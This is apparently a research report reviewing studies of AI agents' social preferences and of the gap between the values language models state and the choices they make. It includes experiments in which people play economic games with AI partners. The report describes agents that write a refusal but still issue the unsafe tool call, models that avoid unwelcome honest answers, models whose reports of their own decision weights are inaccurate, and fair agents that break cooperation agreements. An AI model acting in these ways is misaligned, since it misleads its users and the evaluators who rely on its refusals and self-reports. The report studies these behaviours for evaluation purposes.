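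A summary can still be useful if it predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to produce it. Horton and colleagues tested this with human choices rather than an agent's. They found the mixture of fair, efficient and self-interested agents that best matched human choices in simple dictator games. For GPT-4o, this was 10% fair, 37% efficient and 53% self-interested. They then used the mixtures to predict human choices in two-stage games, where one player decides whether to let the other choose. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without instructions. So preferences estimated in one kind of game help somewhat to predict choices in another. But with an error of 0.094, a typical prediction of the share of people choosing an option was still off by about 31 percentage points.

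The evidence is less encouraging for AI agents' own preferences. A β estimated from Mistral Small 3.1's third-person offers would badly overestimate its first-person offers. The self-interested agent in the Lu experiment looked perfectly selfish in its second moves in the prisoner's dilemma, but it returned money in more than half of its trust games.

Neither team tried the most direct test, fitting a utility to some of a model's choices and predicting the rest. Lu and colleagues' estimates suggest a simple version. With a β of 0.61, GPT-4o should return cooperation whenever the payoff is higher than the payoff from exploiting its partner, minus guilt. If exploiting gives it 90 and leaves the partner with 10, that is 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41 points, ignoring its very small κ. Mutual cooperation paid at least 45 in every set of payoffs they used, so the utility predicts that GPT-4o would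 nearly always return cooperation, as it did. But a model that follows the rule "always return cooperation" would do the same.

The two explanations make different predictions if the payoff for mutual cooperation is only 30. The utility predicts that GPT-4o will defect, while the simple rule predicts that it will keep cooperating. An evaluator could run this test in an afternoon, preferably with several wordings. Using an estimated β to decide whether an agent is ready for release would be risky without such a check.

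## The gap between what models say they value and what they choose

Estimating an agent's preferences from its choices takes hundreds of games. Asking the agent what it values would take much less work, but it only helps if the answers predict behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested this with broad values such as privacy, care or loyalty, and most report that the answers predict behaviour poorly. But the size of the gap between answers and behaviour depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and some published results overstate it.

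### Comparing two rankings

A common method has five steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between two values in the abstract, such as privacy and care, and repeat this for every pair.
2. Rank the values by how often the model picks each one. This is the stated ranking.
3. Give the model concrete dilemmas in which different values support different actions.
4. Rank the values again by how often the model picks the actions they support. This is the revealed ranking.
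5. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation is usually Spearman's ρ (rho), which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Here is an invented example with two possible revealed rankings:

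| Value | Stated rank | Revealed rank, model A | Revealed rank, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Care | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Σd²** | | 4 | 32 |
| **ρ** | | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Four of model A's values move by one place each, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In model B, only the top and bottom values swap places, but ρ is 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. Because the formula squares the differences in rank, one or two values that move a long way can determine the result.

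Short rankings can also match by chance. One in fifteen random orderings of five values has a ρ of 0.8 or more. With sixteen values, about 95% of random orderings fall between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used this method in a framework called LitmusValues. They took sixteen values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To get the models' stated rankings, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, which makes 1,200 questions.

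The revealed rankings come from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values behind each action. Each choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other one. The Elo system, invented to rate chess players, then turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

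The correlation between the models' stated rankings of values and the rankings implied by their choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With sixteen values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. The most striking difference was in privacy, which both models ranked 14th when asked and 1st in their choices. This alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25. The models probably understood the names of the values, because adding definitions to the questions hardly changed their stated rankings.

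However, counting wins in this way can make a consistent model look inconsistent, because one action can support several values at once. Suppose a model ranks honesty first, care second and professionalism third, and always follows that ranking. It then faces ten dilemmas in which honesty and professionalism support one action and care supports the other. The model picks the honest action every time, so professionalism gets ten wins and care gets ten losses. Care falls to last place even though the model followed its stated ranking in every dilemma.

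Researchers could check how much this matters without running a model. They could work out which action the stated ranking implies in each of the 3,000 dilemmas and calculate ρ from those choices. They should then compare a real model's ρ with that figure rather than with 1.

### Do both questions test the same value?

A choice contradicts a stated principle only if the principle clearly implies a different choice. This is harder to arrange than it sounds.

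Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and 124 corresponding concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the concrete scenarios, it chose to steer a car into one pedestrian to save five people, but not into two pedestrians. The researchers count the choice not to hit two as a deviation from the model's stated principle. But the general question was about one life, and someone could consistently accept that trade and reject a worse one.

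They also asked GPT-4.1 whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and it said yes. In the scenarios, someone who contributes 5% less than others asks for equal bonuses, and the model has to explain the request. When that person was a colleague, GPT-4.1 answered that he wanted more money, but when it was "you", it answered that performance is hard to measure. This double standard is revealing, but it concerns people's motives, not how bonuses should be divided.

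*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports a much larger test, called ValueActionLens. It combines 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values into 7,392 cases, each with one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. Seven models rated how much they agreed with each value in that setting, then chose between the two actions. In one mismatch, a model asked about work in India rejects "social power" as a value but picks an action that involves making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Many good managers would probably give the same two answers, because they would see the action as management rather than the domination that "social power" suggests.

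Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested people as well as models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that represent different values. Ten models answered these questions and a standard 40-item questionnaire about values. Fifty-five people in the US, 47 of whom passed the attention checks, answered the same questionnaire but only about 110 of the advice questions each.

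The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices (Pearson's r, which compares scores instead of ranks) was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Both correlations use only ten values, so neither is clearly different from zero, and the difference between them means very little. The result is still a reason not to assume that a low correlation is peculiar to models.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Individual people differed widely, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but their average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of the models. One possible reason is that some of the actions are simply better advice. In one question, a mother is upset that the father plans to introduce their son to a new partner without consulting her. Two of the options are to insist on being consulted about all future plans and to propose a meeting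 to clarify what the parents had agreed. Someone who values power could easily recommend the meeting because it is more likely to work. If many of the questions are like this one, the choices measure common sense as well as values, so we should expect them to correlate only weakly with a values questionnaire.

### Scores that exaggerate the gap

Gu and colleagues measured the gap as the KL divergence between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows it. In their worked example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general questions and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios. The difference is 32 percentage points and the KL divergence is 0.11. (They use base-10 logarithms, so their figures need multiplying by 2.3 to be comparable with the natural-log figures earlier in the report.)

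They found an average KL divergence of 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the average difference was nearly the same, at 37 and 36 percentage points. They interpret the higher divergence as a sign of deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But both measures come from the same answers, and KL divergence is more sensitive to choices that a model never endorsed. With their formula, a model that always endorses a principle and follows it 80% of the time scores 0.38, while a model that endorses it 60% of the time and follows it 40% of the time scores 0.03. Both have shifted by 20 points, but only the second has changed which principle it usually favours.

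ValueActionLens has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues report an "alignment rate" of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sounds as if the models contradict themselves most of the time. In fact, the share of mismatched cases was between 14% and 19% for all seven models. The alignment rate is an F1 score, which here works out as

F1 = 2 × shared rejections / (2 × shared rejections + mismatches)

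A shared rejection is a case in which the model rejects the value both times. Shared rejections are rare because models endorse most values, and the many cases in which a model endorses a value both times don't count. The table shows the effect of counting these shared endorsements. The chance rates and the last row are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and counts.

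| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which statement and action match | 81% | 85% |
| Matches expected by chance | 78% | 71% |
| F1, counting shared rejections | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| F1, counting shared endorsements | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance lowers their scores. The comparison with chance is the most informative, because if a model endorses nearly everything, its statements and actions will match most of the time even if they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely does better than chance, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about its actions from its statements. GPT-4o mini's statements are of some use in predicting its actions.

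### Letting a model answer "it depends"

All of these designs push the model to take a side, but some models still give neutral answers. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their analysis because it answered 84% of their general questions neutrally. When a model has no real preference but has to choose, its answer may depend on the wording or on which option comes first.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran LitmusValues on 24 models and varied whether the models could also answer that two options were equal or that it depends. They excluded these neutral answers when they calculated the rankings.

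| Options in the abstract questions | Options in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two, "equal" or "depends" | Two | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two, "equal" or "depends" | Two, "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes comparisons in which the model was only guessing, and the remaining comparisons predict its choices better. Mahajan and colleagues also wrote more uniform questions than those in the original LitmusValues, which may have helped.

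A ρ of 0.7 means that when Llama 3.1 405B takes a side in its abstract answers, its choices tend to agree with those answers. But between 48% and 100% of the abstract answers were neutral, depending on the model, so even the most decisive model took a side only about half the time. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that a model's statements describe its values well in general.

More capable models also had higher correlations in this setup (a Spearman correlation of 0.58 among the 16 models with a capability score, p = .02), but not with forced answers to both sets of questions. The evidence for the relationship is fairly weak, because Pearson's r for the same 16 models was 0.42 and not significant.

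When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models largely stopped choosing between the two options. The 8B versions of Mistral 3 almost never chose one, and Gemma 3 4B called the options equal about 70% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded a model only if more than 99% of its answers were neutral, but a model at 98% leaves only 60 choices from which to rank sixteen values. A ρ near zero in this condition mostly reflects having too few choices to measure, and they rightly call the correlation an unreliable summary here.

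"It depends" is often the best answer to an abstract question. Chiu and colleagues found that models ranked privacy about six places higher in situations that affected people than in those that affected other AI systems, so no single answer about the importance of privacy could be accurate for both. "It depends" is less satisfying when a dilemma already gives the facts, though a careful person might still want to know more. An agent that has to accept or reject an offer can't answer that way. Evaluators should therefore usually allow neutral answers to abstract questions, force a choice in dilemmas, and report how often the model was neutral.

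### Giving a model its own stated values

If the gap arises because models don't take their stated values into account in a dilemma, reminding them of those values should narrow it. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values, with definitions, into its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). They told the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side of the dilemma and always choose the action supported by the higher-ranked of the two.

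This didn't reliably bring the rankings closer together. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many others, including the Claude models, got worse. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that a list of values in the prompt often can't override a model's existing tendencies.

The scoring may be partly to blame. Even if a model obeyed the instruction perfectly, the scoring would still count a win for every low-ranked value that happened to support the chosen action, as in the example with professionalism. Counting how often the model chose the action that its ranking required would be more informative.

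The number of values in the list probably matters too. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Andy Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of steering. According to Mahajan and colleagues, that steering improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Models do well with a single value. When Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best represented a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Asking them to answer as a person who strongly holds that value reduced accuracy only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average.

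Exact numbers also help, but only partly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had four models decide whether patients had a disease, with the option to defer. It also asked the models for the probability of disease in each case, to infer how they weighed different mistakes. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then, leaving deferral aside, a model should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 1 in 11. A model that does so only above 1 in 3 is choosing as if a missed disease were just twice as bad.

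When the researchers told the models which weights to use, the weights implied by their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often undershot or overshot the target. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. An evaluator who gives an agent a list of values therefore has to test whether it follows them.

### Insincerity, artefact or no settled preference?

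The gap has at least three possible explanations. The model may be insincere, misrepresenting how it will choose. The gap may be an artefact of the exact questions, answer options and scoring used in the elicitation protocol. Or the model may have no settled preference to find, either by asking it or by observing its choices.

If models described themselves insincerely to look good, they should overstate admirable values. Yamin and colleagues found something like this in the medical cases. When asked what weights they used, models often exaggerated how much worse it was to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, and a responsible doctor might be expected to stress that difference. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet understated the importance of privacy, which would be unlikely to make them look good.

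A model's flattering description of itself can also be an honest mistake. The weights that models reported predicted only 24% to 60% of their decisions correctly, while weights fitted to those decisions matched 61% to 82%. The fitted weights have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Still, the weights that GPT-5 reported with minimal effort did worse than picking one of the three options at random, which would be right a third of the time. It seems more likely that the model repeated a common view about medical errors than that it knew its real weights and hid them.

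Models can report some of what guides their decisions. In an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked models for the probability of a disease and separately for a decision. The decisions contained some information about who was ill that the stated probabilities lacked, so the probabilities did not capture everything the models knew. The strongest models' decisions added very little, however, so a strong model's statements about facts may be a better guide to its decisions than its statements about priorities.

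Experiments on models' internals suggest how this gap could arise without lying. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied three open-weight models that could correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. The models still held the information that the action was unsafe when they chose. But pushing their internal activity towards the judgement "block" changed their preferred action much less than intervening on the action directly. The judgement and the choice seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms. Such a model could answer sincerely, in whatever sense that applies to a model, and then act differently.

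The best evidence that the gap is an artefact of the protocol is the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, which required no change to the model. Answer length can matter too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared the values that five small models expressed in short and longer answers, and found only weak correlations. Mahajan and colleagues also note that the models in Liu's study shifted from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options.

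**Models may have no settled preferences.** The high rates of neutral answers fit this reading, and so does another of Nair and Wang's results. The values in long answers correlated just as weakly with those in other long answers that contained a different number of arguments. If a model had a fixed ranking of values, it should be recognisable in both.

But models don't choose at random. Chiu and colleagues used Krippendorff's α, on which 1 means perfect agreement, to measure how consistent each ranking was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for its choices across five types of setting and 0.55 for its statements across five wordings. GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 0.69 and 0.63. Huang and colleagues found that when they reworded the prompt, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for choices in scenarios.

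It is hard to tell whether the gap is an artefact of how the questions are asked or a sign that the model lacks a settled preference, because changes in wording or answer options matter most when the preference is weak. The evidence best fits a combination of the two, in which models have fairly stable habits within one kind of question but no single ranking of values that governs all kinds. Insincerity has the least support as an explanation, although these experiments were not designed to detect a model that deliberately hides its preferences. Whichever explanation is right, an agent's account of its values can't replace a test of its choices, and choices in one kind of task may not predict those in another.

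### Choosing in a dilemma is still not acting

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects to Gu and colleagues' scenarios because a model's choice in a written dilemma affects no one. A model that says it would steer a car into a pedestrian is answering a hypothetical question and has no reason to think it is driving. On this view, most of the studies above compare models' abstract statements with their more detailed ones.

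Wang and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between two questions and then had to answer the one they picked. They strongly avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Few models would list "avoiding awkward truths" among their values, so a questionnaire probably wouldn't detect this. The design is a clear improvement, though it's uncertain whether doing a task burdens a model at all, as it would a person.

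Other experiments test how hard models work. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave agents a task that led to a donation and found that their persistence depended on who would receive the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they had consistently chosen earlier as a reward for good work. It concludes that such preferences shouldn't be taken as evidence of an incentive to act, although telling the models directly to do better did affect the quality of their work. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because persistence and quality are different outcomes, and a donation that results from the task may affect models differently from a promised reward. But they show that a consistent ranking of outcomes isn't enough to predict effort.

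The gap is most serious when an agent can use tools. Such an agent writes text for people and also issues tool calls, which instruct other software to do things such as delete a file or send a payment. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, FAccT 2026) found that agents built on several leading models wrote a proper refusal and still proposed the unsafe tool call. If the surrounding software executes tool calls automatically, the unsafe action happens despite the refusal.

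An evaluator who reads only the conversation would record a safe refusal. Yu and colleagues also found that blocking execution doesn't necessarily stop agents from proposing such actions, so a clean record may be due to the block rather than the agent. Likewise, in a test of social conduct, if an agent promises B an even split of £10 and then submits a payment of £1, the evaluator has to score the payment.

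### How much of this concerns cooperation and fairness

Very little of this evidence is about how an agent treats a partner. The LitmusValues dilemmas cover risks such as deception and power-seeking. ValueActionLens includes equality and loyalty, but only as two of 56 values. The Reddit scenarios often involve conflicts between people, but the model gives advice and isn't involved in the conflict.

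Gu and colleagues come closer by asking five general questions about equality and fairness and four about reciprocity. The table shows the average difference between how much models endorse a principle and how much they follow it.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and fairness | 20 points | 25 points |
| Reciprocity | 62 points | 29 points |
| All 23 questions | 37 points | 36 points |

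GPT-4.1's result for reciprocity would be worrying in an agent that has to return favours. In one of the four cases, it reached the maximum KL divergence the formula allows, which means it always followed a principle it had never endorsed. But four cases are too few to show that models are generally less consistent about reciprocity, and Gemini's results don't show the same pattern.

The most relevant study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), tested three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model first made fifteen sets of simple choices, such as how to divide money between itself and someone else, which were used to estimate its preferences. The models then played three games with a scripted partner: a public goods game, a game in which players contribute to avoid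 a shared loss, and one in which they draw on a common resource that can run out.

To connect the two, they used a utility function similar to the Fehr–Schmidt model, except that it treats being ahead and being behind alike and can also give weight to the partner's money. Without its environmental part and a constant scaling factor, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y|

where X is the agent's money, Y is the partner's, m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner, and e is the dislike of inequality. Suppose m, a and e are all 0.5, and each token the agent contributes costs it 0.6 and gives the partner 0.8. The money part of the utility then rises by 0.05 per token. If the agent is well ahead, contributing also narrows the gap by 1.4, which adds 0.7. If it is behind, contributing widens the gap and subtracts 0.7. The agent would therefore give everything when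 it is far enough ahead and nothing when it is behind, without any change in its preferences.

Abels and colleagues also allowed for mistakes and habits, such as thinking only one round ahead or repeating the previous move. Otherwise, an agent that plans badly could look selfish.

Even so, the preferences from the simple choices did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although preferences fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. The simple tasks already measured choices rather than opinions, so models' poor descriptions of themselves aren't the only reason their cooperation is hard to predict. How an agent divides money when nobody can respond may not show how it will treat a partner over several rounds.

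It would be easy to test directly whether an agent's choices match what it says about fairness. An evaluator could ask the agent how much of a £10 windfall it should give to another player, with "it depends" as one of the options, and then let it make real payments in the dictator game under several wordings. The stated and actual amounts would both be in pounds, so the evaluator could compare them without deciding which values lie behind which action.

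## Testing agents with human partners

In most of the tests so far, the agent plays with a program, another model or nobody. These tests show whether the agent behaves as people do, or as people think it should, but not how people respond to it. To measure people's responses, an evaluator has to have people play with the agent and record their choices.

An agent's own behaviour is a poor guide to whether people will cooperate with it, because people tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person. This machine penalty also exists outside the laboratory. Drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, as *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* points out, so a car that always gives way might wait there for a long time.

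### Setting up a live test

An evaluator has to decide what to tell participants about their partner. Hiding that the partner is a machine can reduce the penalty people apply to machines, but it deceives participants, and the test no longer measures how they treat an agent they know is a machine. One compromise is to tell them that the partner may be a human or a machine.

Letting the players talk can also change the result. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Jacob Crandall and colleagues in which a program could send pre-written remarks. The remarks roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level between two people. Agents built on LLMs can hold a real conversation, so a test that doesn't let them talk may underestimate them.

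People who meet the same partner repeatedly may cooperate out of self-interest. Giving them a new partner in every round removes that motive. Which design is better depends on how the agent will be used. A shop's customer-service agent may never deal with the same person twice, while a procurement agent may negotiate with one supplier for years.

Participants should also earn real money from their choices, and the evaluator has to decide who receives the agent's winnings. If nobody receives them, a person who cooperates with the agent gives up money without benefiting anyone, so even a generous person could sensibly refuse to cooperate.

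Finally, the test needs a control group in which people play with each other under the same rules. If 60% of participants cooperate with an agent, that could reflect a large machine penalty or none, depending on how many would have cooperated with a person.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair partners

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, compared three kinds of agent with human partners. According to the preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities took part. Half knew whether they were playing with humans or machines, and the other half knew only that either was possible. In each half, 144 people played with other people and 144 with each kind of agent.

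Everyone played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that their partner would be new each time. In each round, each player sent two messages, then chose "A" (cooperate) or "B" (defect) and saw the result. Participants earned between 30.6 and 111 yuan, with an average of 63.4, depending on their scores and a bonus for accurate guesses about other participants.

All the agents ran on GPT-4 with the same instructions for reasoning about the game, and only their role descriptions differed. The cooperative agent's role was to assist its human partner, the selfish agent's was to pursue only its own interest, and the fair agent's was to balance its own interest with the collective one, giving slightly more weight to its own. None of the prompts included an instruction to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

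The table shows how much participants cooperated with each agent when they knew it was a machine. Cohen's d is the difference from the human–human group in standard deviations. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, shows how often a random person from the human–human group cooperated more than a random person from the agent's group, counting ties as half.

| Partner | Cohen's d | Human–human participant cooperates more |
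|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | −0.11 | About half the time |
| Cooperative agent | −0.52 | 65% |
| Selfish agent | −0.97 | 73% |

(The preprint omits the minus sign from the last d, but people clearly cooperated less with the selfish agent.) The results were similar when participants didn't know whether their partner was a machine.

Only the fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human partner, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .3). But with 144 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.34 to 0.12, so a modest machine penalty could remain. There is stronger evidence that the fair agent drew more cooperation than the cooperative one, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

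People cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated. Players have two selfish reasons to defect in a prisoner's dilemma: they fear that their partner will defect, or they want to exploit a partner who won't. After a few rounds with cooperative agents, participants had little to fear, so most of their defection was probably exploitation. This fits an earlier experiment by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, where people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

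The fair agent did well partly because it reached agreements to cooperate more often than pairs of people did. Participants kept these agreements more often than those they made with the other two agents, although they generally broke promises to agents more often than promises to people. So people can treat agents and human partners differently even when the overall cooperation rate is the same.

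Participants also guessed how often others in their group had cooperated, with a bonus for a correct answer. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those from the human–human group. The researchers conclude that the fair agent established a norm of cooperation, but the question was about what others did, so it measured an empirical expectation rather than a normative one. These estimates were the strongest predictor of a person's own cooperation. However, people gave them after the last round and may have assumed that others had behaved as they themselves had.

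### Do occasional broken promises help?

The fair agent sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. The researchers related how much each participant cooperated to how often the agents broke their promises, and found a curve. If x is the share of promises broken, their coefficients give

2.87x − 9.65x² + 5.96x³

as the change in the tendency to cooperate, compared with agents that break no promises. It peaks when x is about 0.18, returns to zero at about 0.39 and is lowest at about 0.9.

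If this is a logistic regression, the usual model for such data, a participant who cooperates half the time with agents that keep every promise would cooperate 56% of the time at the curve's peak and 31% of the time with agents that break every promise. The initial rise is therefore small compared with the fall that follows.

The curve also doesn't show that broken promises help. The agents that never broke a promise were mostly cooperative, those that broke a few were mostly fair, and those that broke many were mostly selfish. The first part of the curve therefore largely compares cooperative agents with fair ones, which also wrote different messages and reached agreements at different rates. Any of these differences could have caused the rise.

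The agents may also have broken promises partly because of how their human partners behaved. Before each decision, the agents reviewed the conversation and past results, and the fair agents' reasoning shows that they broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. An agent that distrusts its partner's messages is more likely to defect.

The researchers stress reciprocity, meaning that fair agents are willing to cooperate but stop when they don't expect cooperation in return. If people respond to this reciprocity, when an agent breaks a promise matters more than how often. A participant who also broke the agreement may feel that the agent's defection was deserved, while one who kept it will feel cheated.

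An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every participant the same agent and style of message. After an agreement, software would randomly change the agent's choice to defection in 0%, 10% or 20% of rounds. In another group, the agent would defect just as often, but only when its partner's messages suggested that the partner was about to defect. If cooperation rose only in this group, people would be responding to reciprocity. Until someone runs a test like this, developers have no good reason to build agents that break agreements.

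### One exchange of messages

Anwar and Georgalos studied what happens when people play with the same agent repeatedly. Participants played seven games with GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so games would last five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. The researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen game, at 8p a point.

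Participants always knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. The experiment had 234 participants in four groups:

| Partner and communication | Participants | Share of rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

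Cooperation was 35 percentage points higher when players chatted once at the start of each game, and further chats added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same in all three groups, nearly always cooperating at the start and rarely defecting first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in almost all of those games.

Chat may have worked mainly by telling people how the AI would play. Suppose a selfish person thinks that the partner will either always defect, or cooperate until someone defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Over an average of five rounds, the person can expect:

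| | Partner cooperates until someone defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Start by cooperating, then defect if the partner does | 5 × 30 = 150 | 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 |
| Always defect | 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 | 5 × 17 = 85 |

Cooperating gains 45 points in the first case and loses 17 in the second, so it is the better choice if the probability of the first case is above 17/62, or about 27%. A short conversation could easily make people that confident. In the first round, before participants had seen the AI make any choice in that game, cooperation rose from 58% without chat to about 92% with it.

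A high cooperation rate in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean that people treated the AI as a social partner, because a purely selfish person who understood the rules and believed the AI would also have cooperated. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, defecting always earned more in the current round and nobody met the same partner again.

Anwar and Georgalos find no machine penalty in games where partners can chat before every round. Participants cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person, although the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. These results are good evidence against a large penalty when partners can chat.

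It is less clear that chat made a penalty *disappear*, because the experiment had no group in which people played with each other without chat. For comparison, Anwar and Georgalos use an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which people who couldn't chat cooperated with each other only 26% of the time. That is much less than the 49% with the AI, so there is no machine penalty in this comparison even without chat. But one in ten actions in the earlier experiment registered wrongly, which makes cooperation riskier, and Anwar and Georgalos rightly don't treat the two cooperation rates as comparable.

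The groups also differed in location and chat time. The people who chatted with the AI played at a laboratory in Lancaster, while the other two groups played in Birmingham. The two laboratories recruit similar students, but every comparison between chat and no chat, or between AI and human partners with chat, is also a comparison between laboratories. Human pairs had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people talking to the AI had 120 seconds, partly because the AI took time to respond.

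Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a partner. This finding needs a correction, because most of the promises and threats in that comparison came from the AI, GPT-5.2. The figure for threats is based on 108 cases, from both people and the AI, in the group that chatted with the AI before every round. The published percentages imply that people made only about 14 of these threats, so at least 94 came from the AI. An agent that carries out only half of its threats may be pleasantly forgiving, but partners who notice will have less reason to keep cooperating.

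### When an AI decides for someone else

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested a situation closer to the £10 case at the beginning of this report, in which an LLM acts for a person who receives the money. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played ultimatum and trust games, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt (in which cooperation pays best if both players choose it, but is risky if the other might not) and a coordination game in which players try to pick the same option. They played online, without chat.

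One player in each pair had support from ChatGPT. In some groups, a coin toss decided whether ChatGPT would choose for that player, and in others the player decided whether to delegate to it. When the use of AI was disclosed, the other player made two choices in each game, one in case the human decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

The researchers combined the choices into a welfare index, which is higher when people are more generous, trusting and cooperative and coordinate better. When chance decided whether ChatGPT took over from the other player, the index was 0.69 for choices toward humans and 0.65 for choices toward ChatGPT. When the other player had deliberately delegated, the figures were 0.71 and 0.63.

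The norm ratings discussed earlier left unclear whether people objected to machines or to delegating. The first pair of numbers helps separate the two, because people treated ChatGPT less well even when nobody had chosen to use it. They may also object to delegation, since the gap was twice as wide when delegation was deliberate. However, about half of that increase came from better treatment of players who decided for themselves, and a separate index of prosocial behaviour towards the AI showed no significant difference between deliberate and random delegation.

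The effects were small but broad. Dvorak and colleagues paired the choices in a simulation and estimate that average earnings fell by 6% when people's choices were directed at the AI. The drop ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. In the coordination game, the share of people choosing the most popular option fell from 64% to 57%. Selfishness can't explain this, because nobody gains by failing to coordinate. People probably found it harder to predict what ChatGPT would pick.

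Letting people personalise the AI did not change how their partners treated it, even though the partners knew about the personalisation. Before the games, some participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT decided according to their answers.

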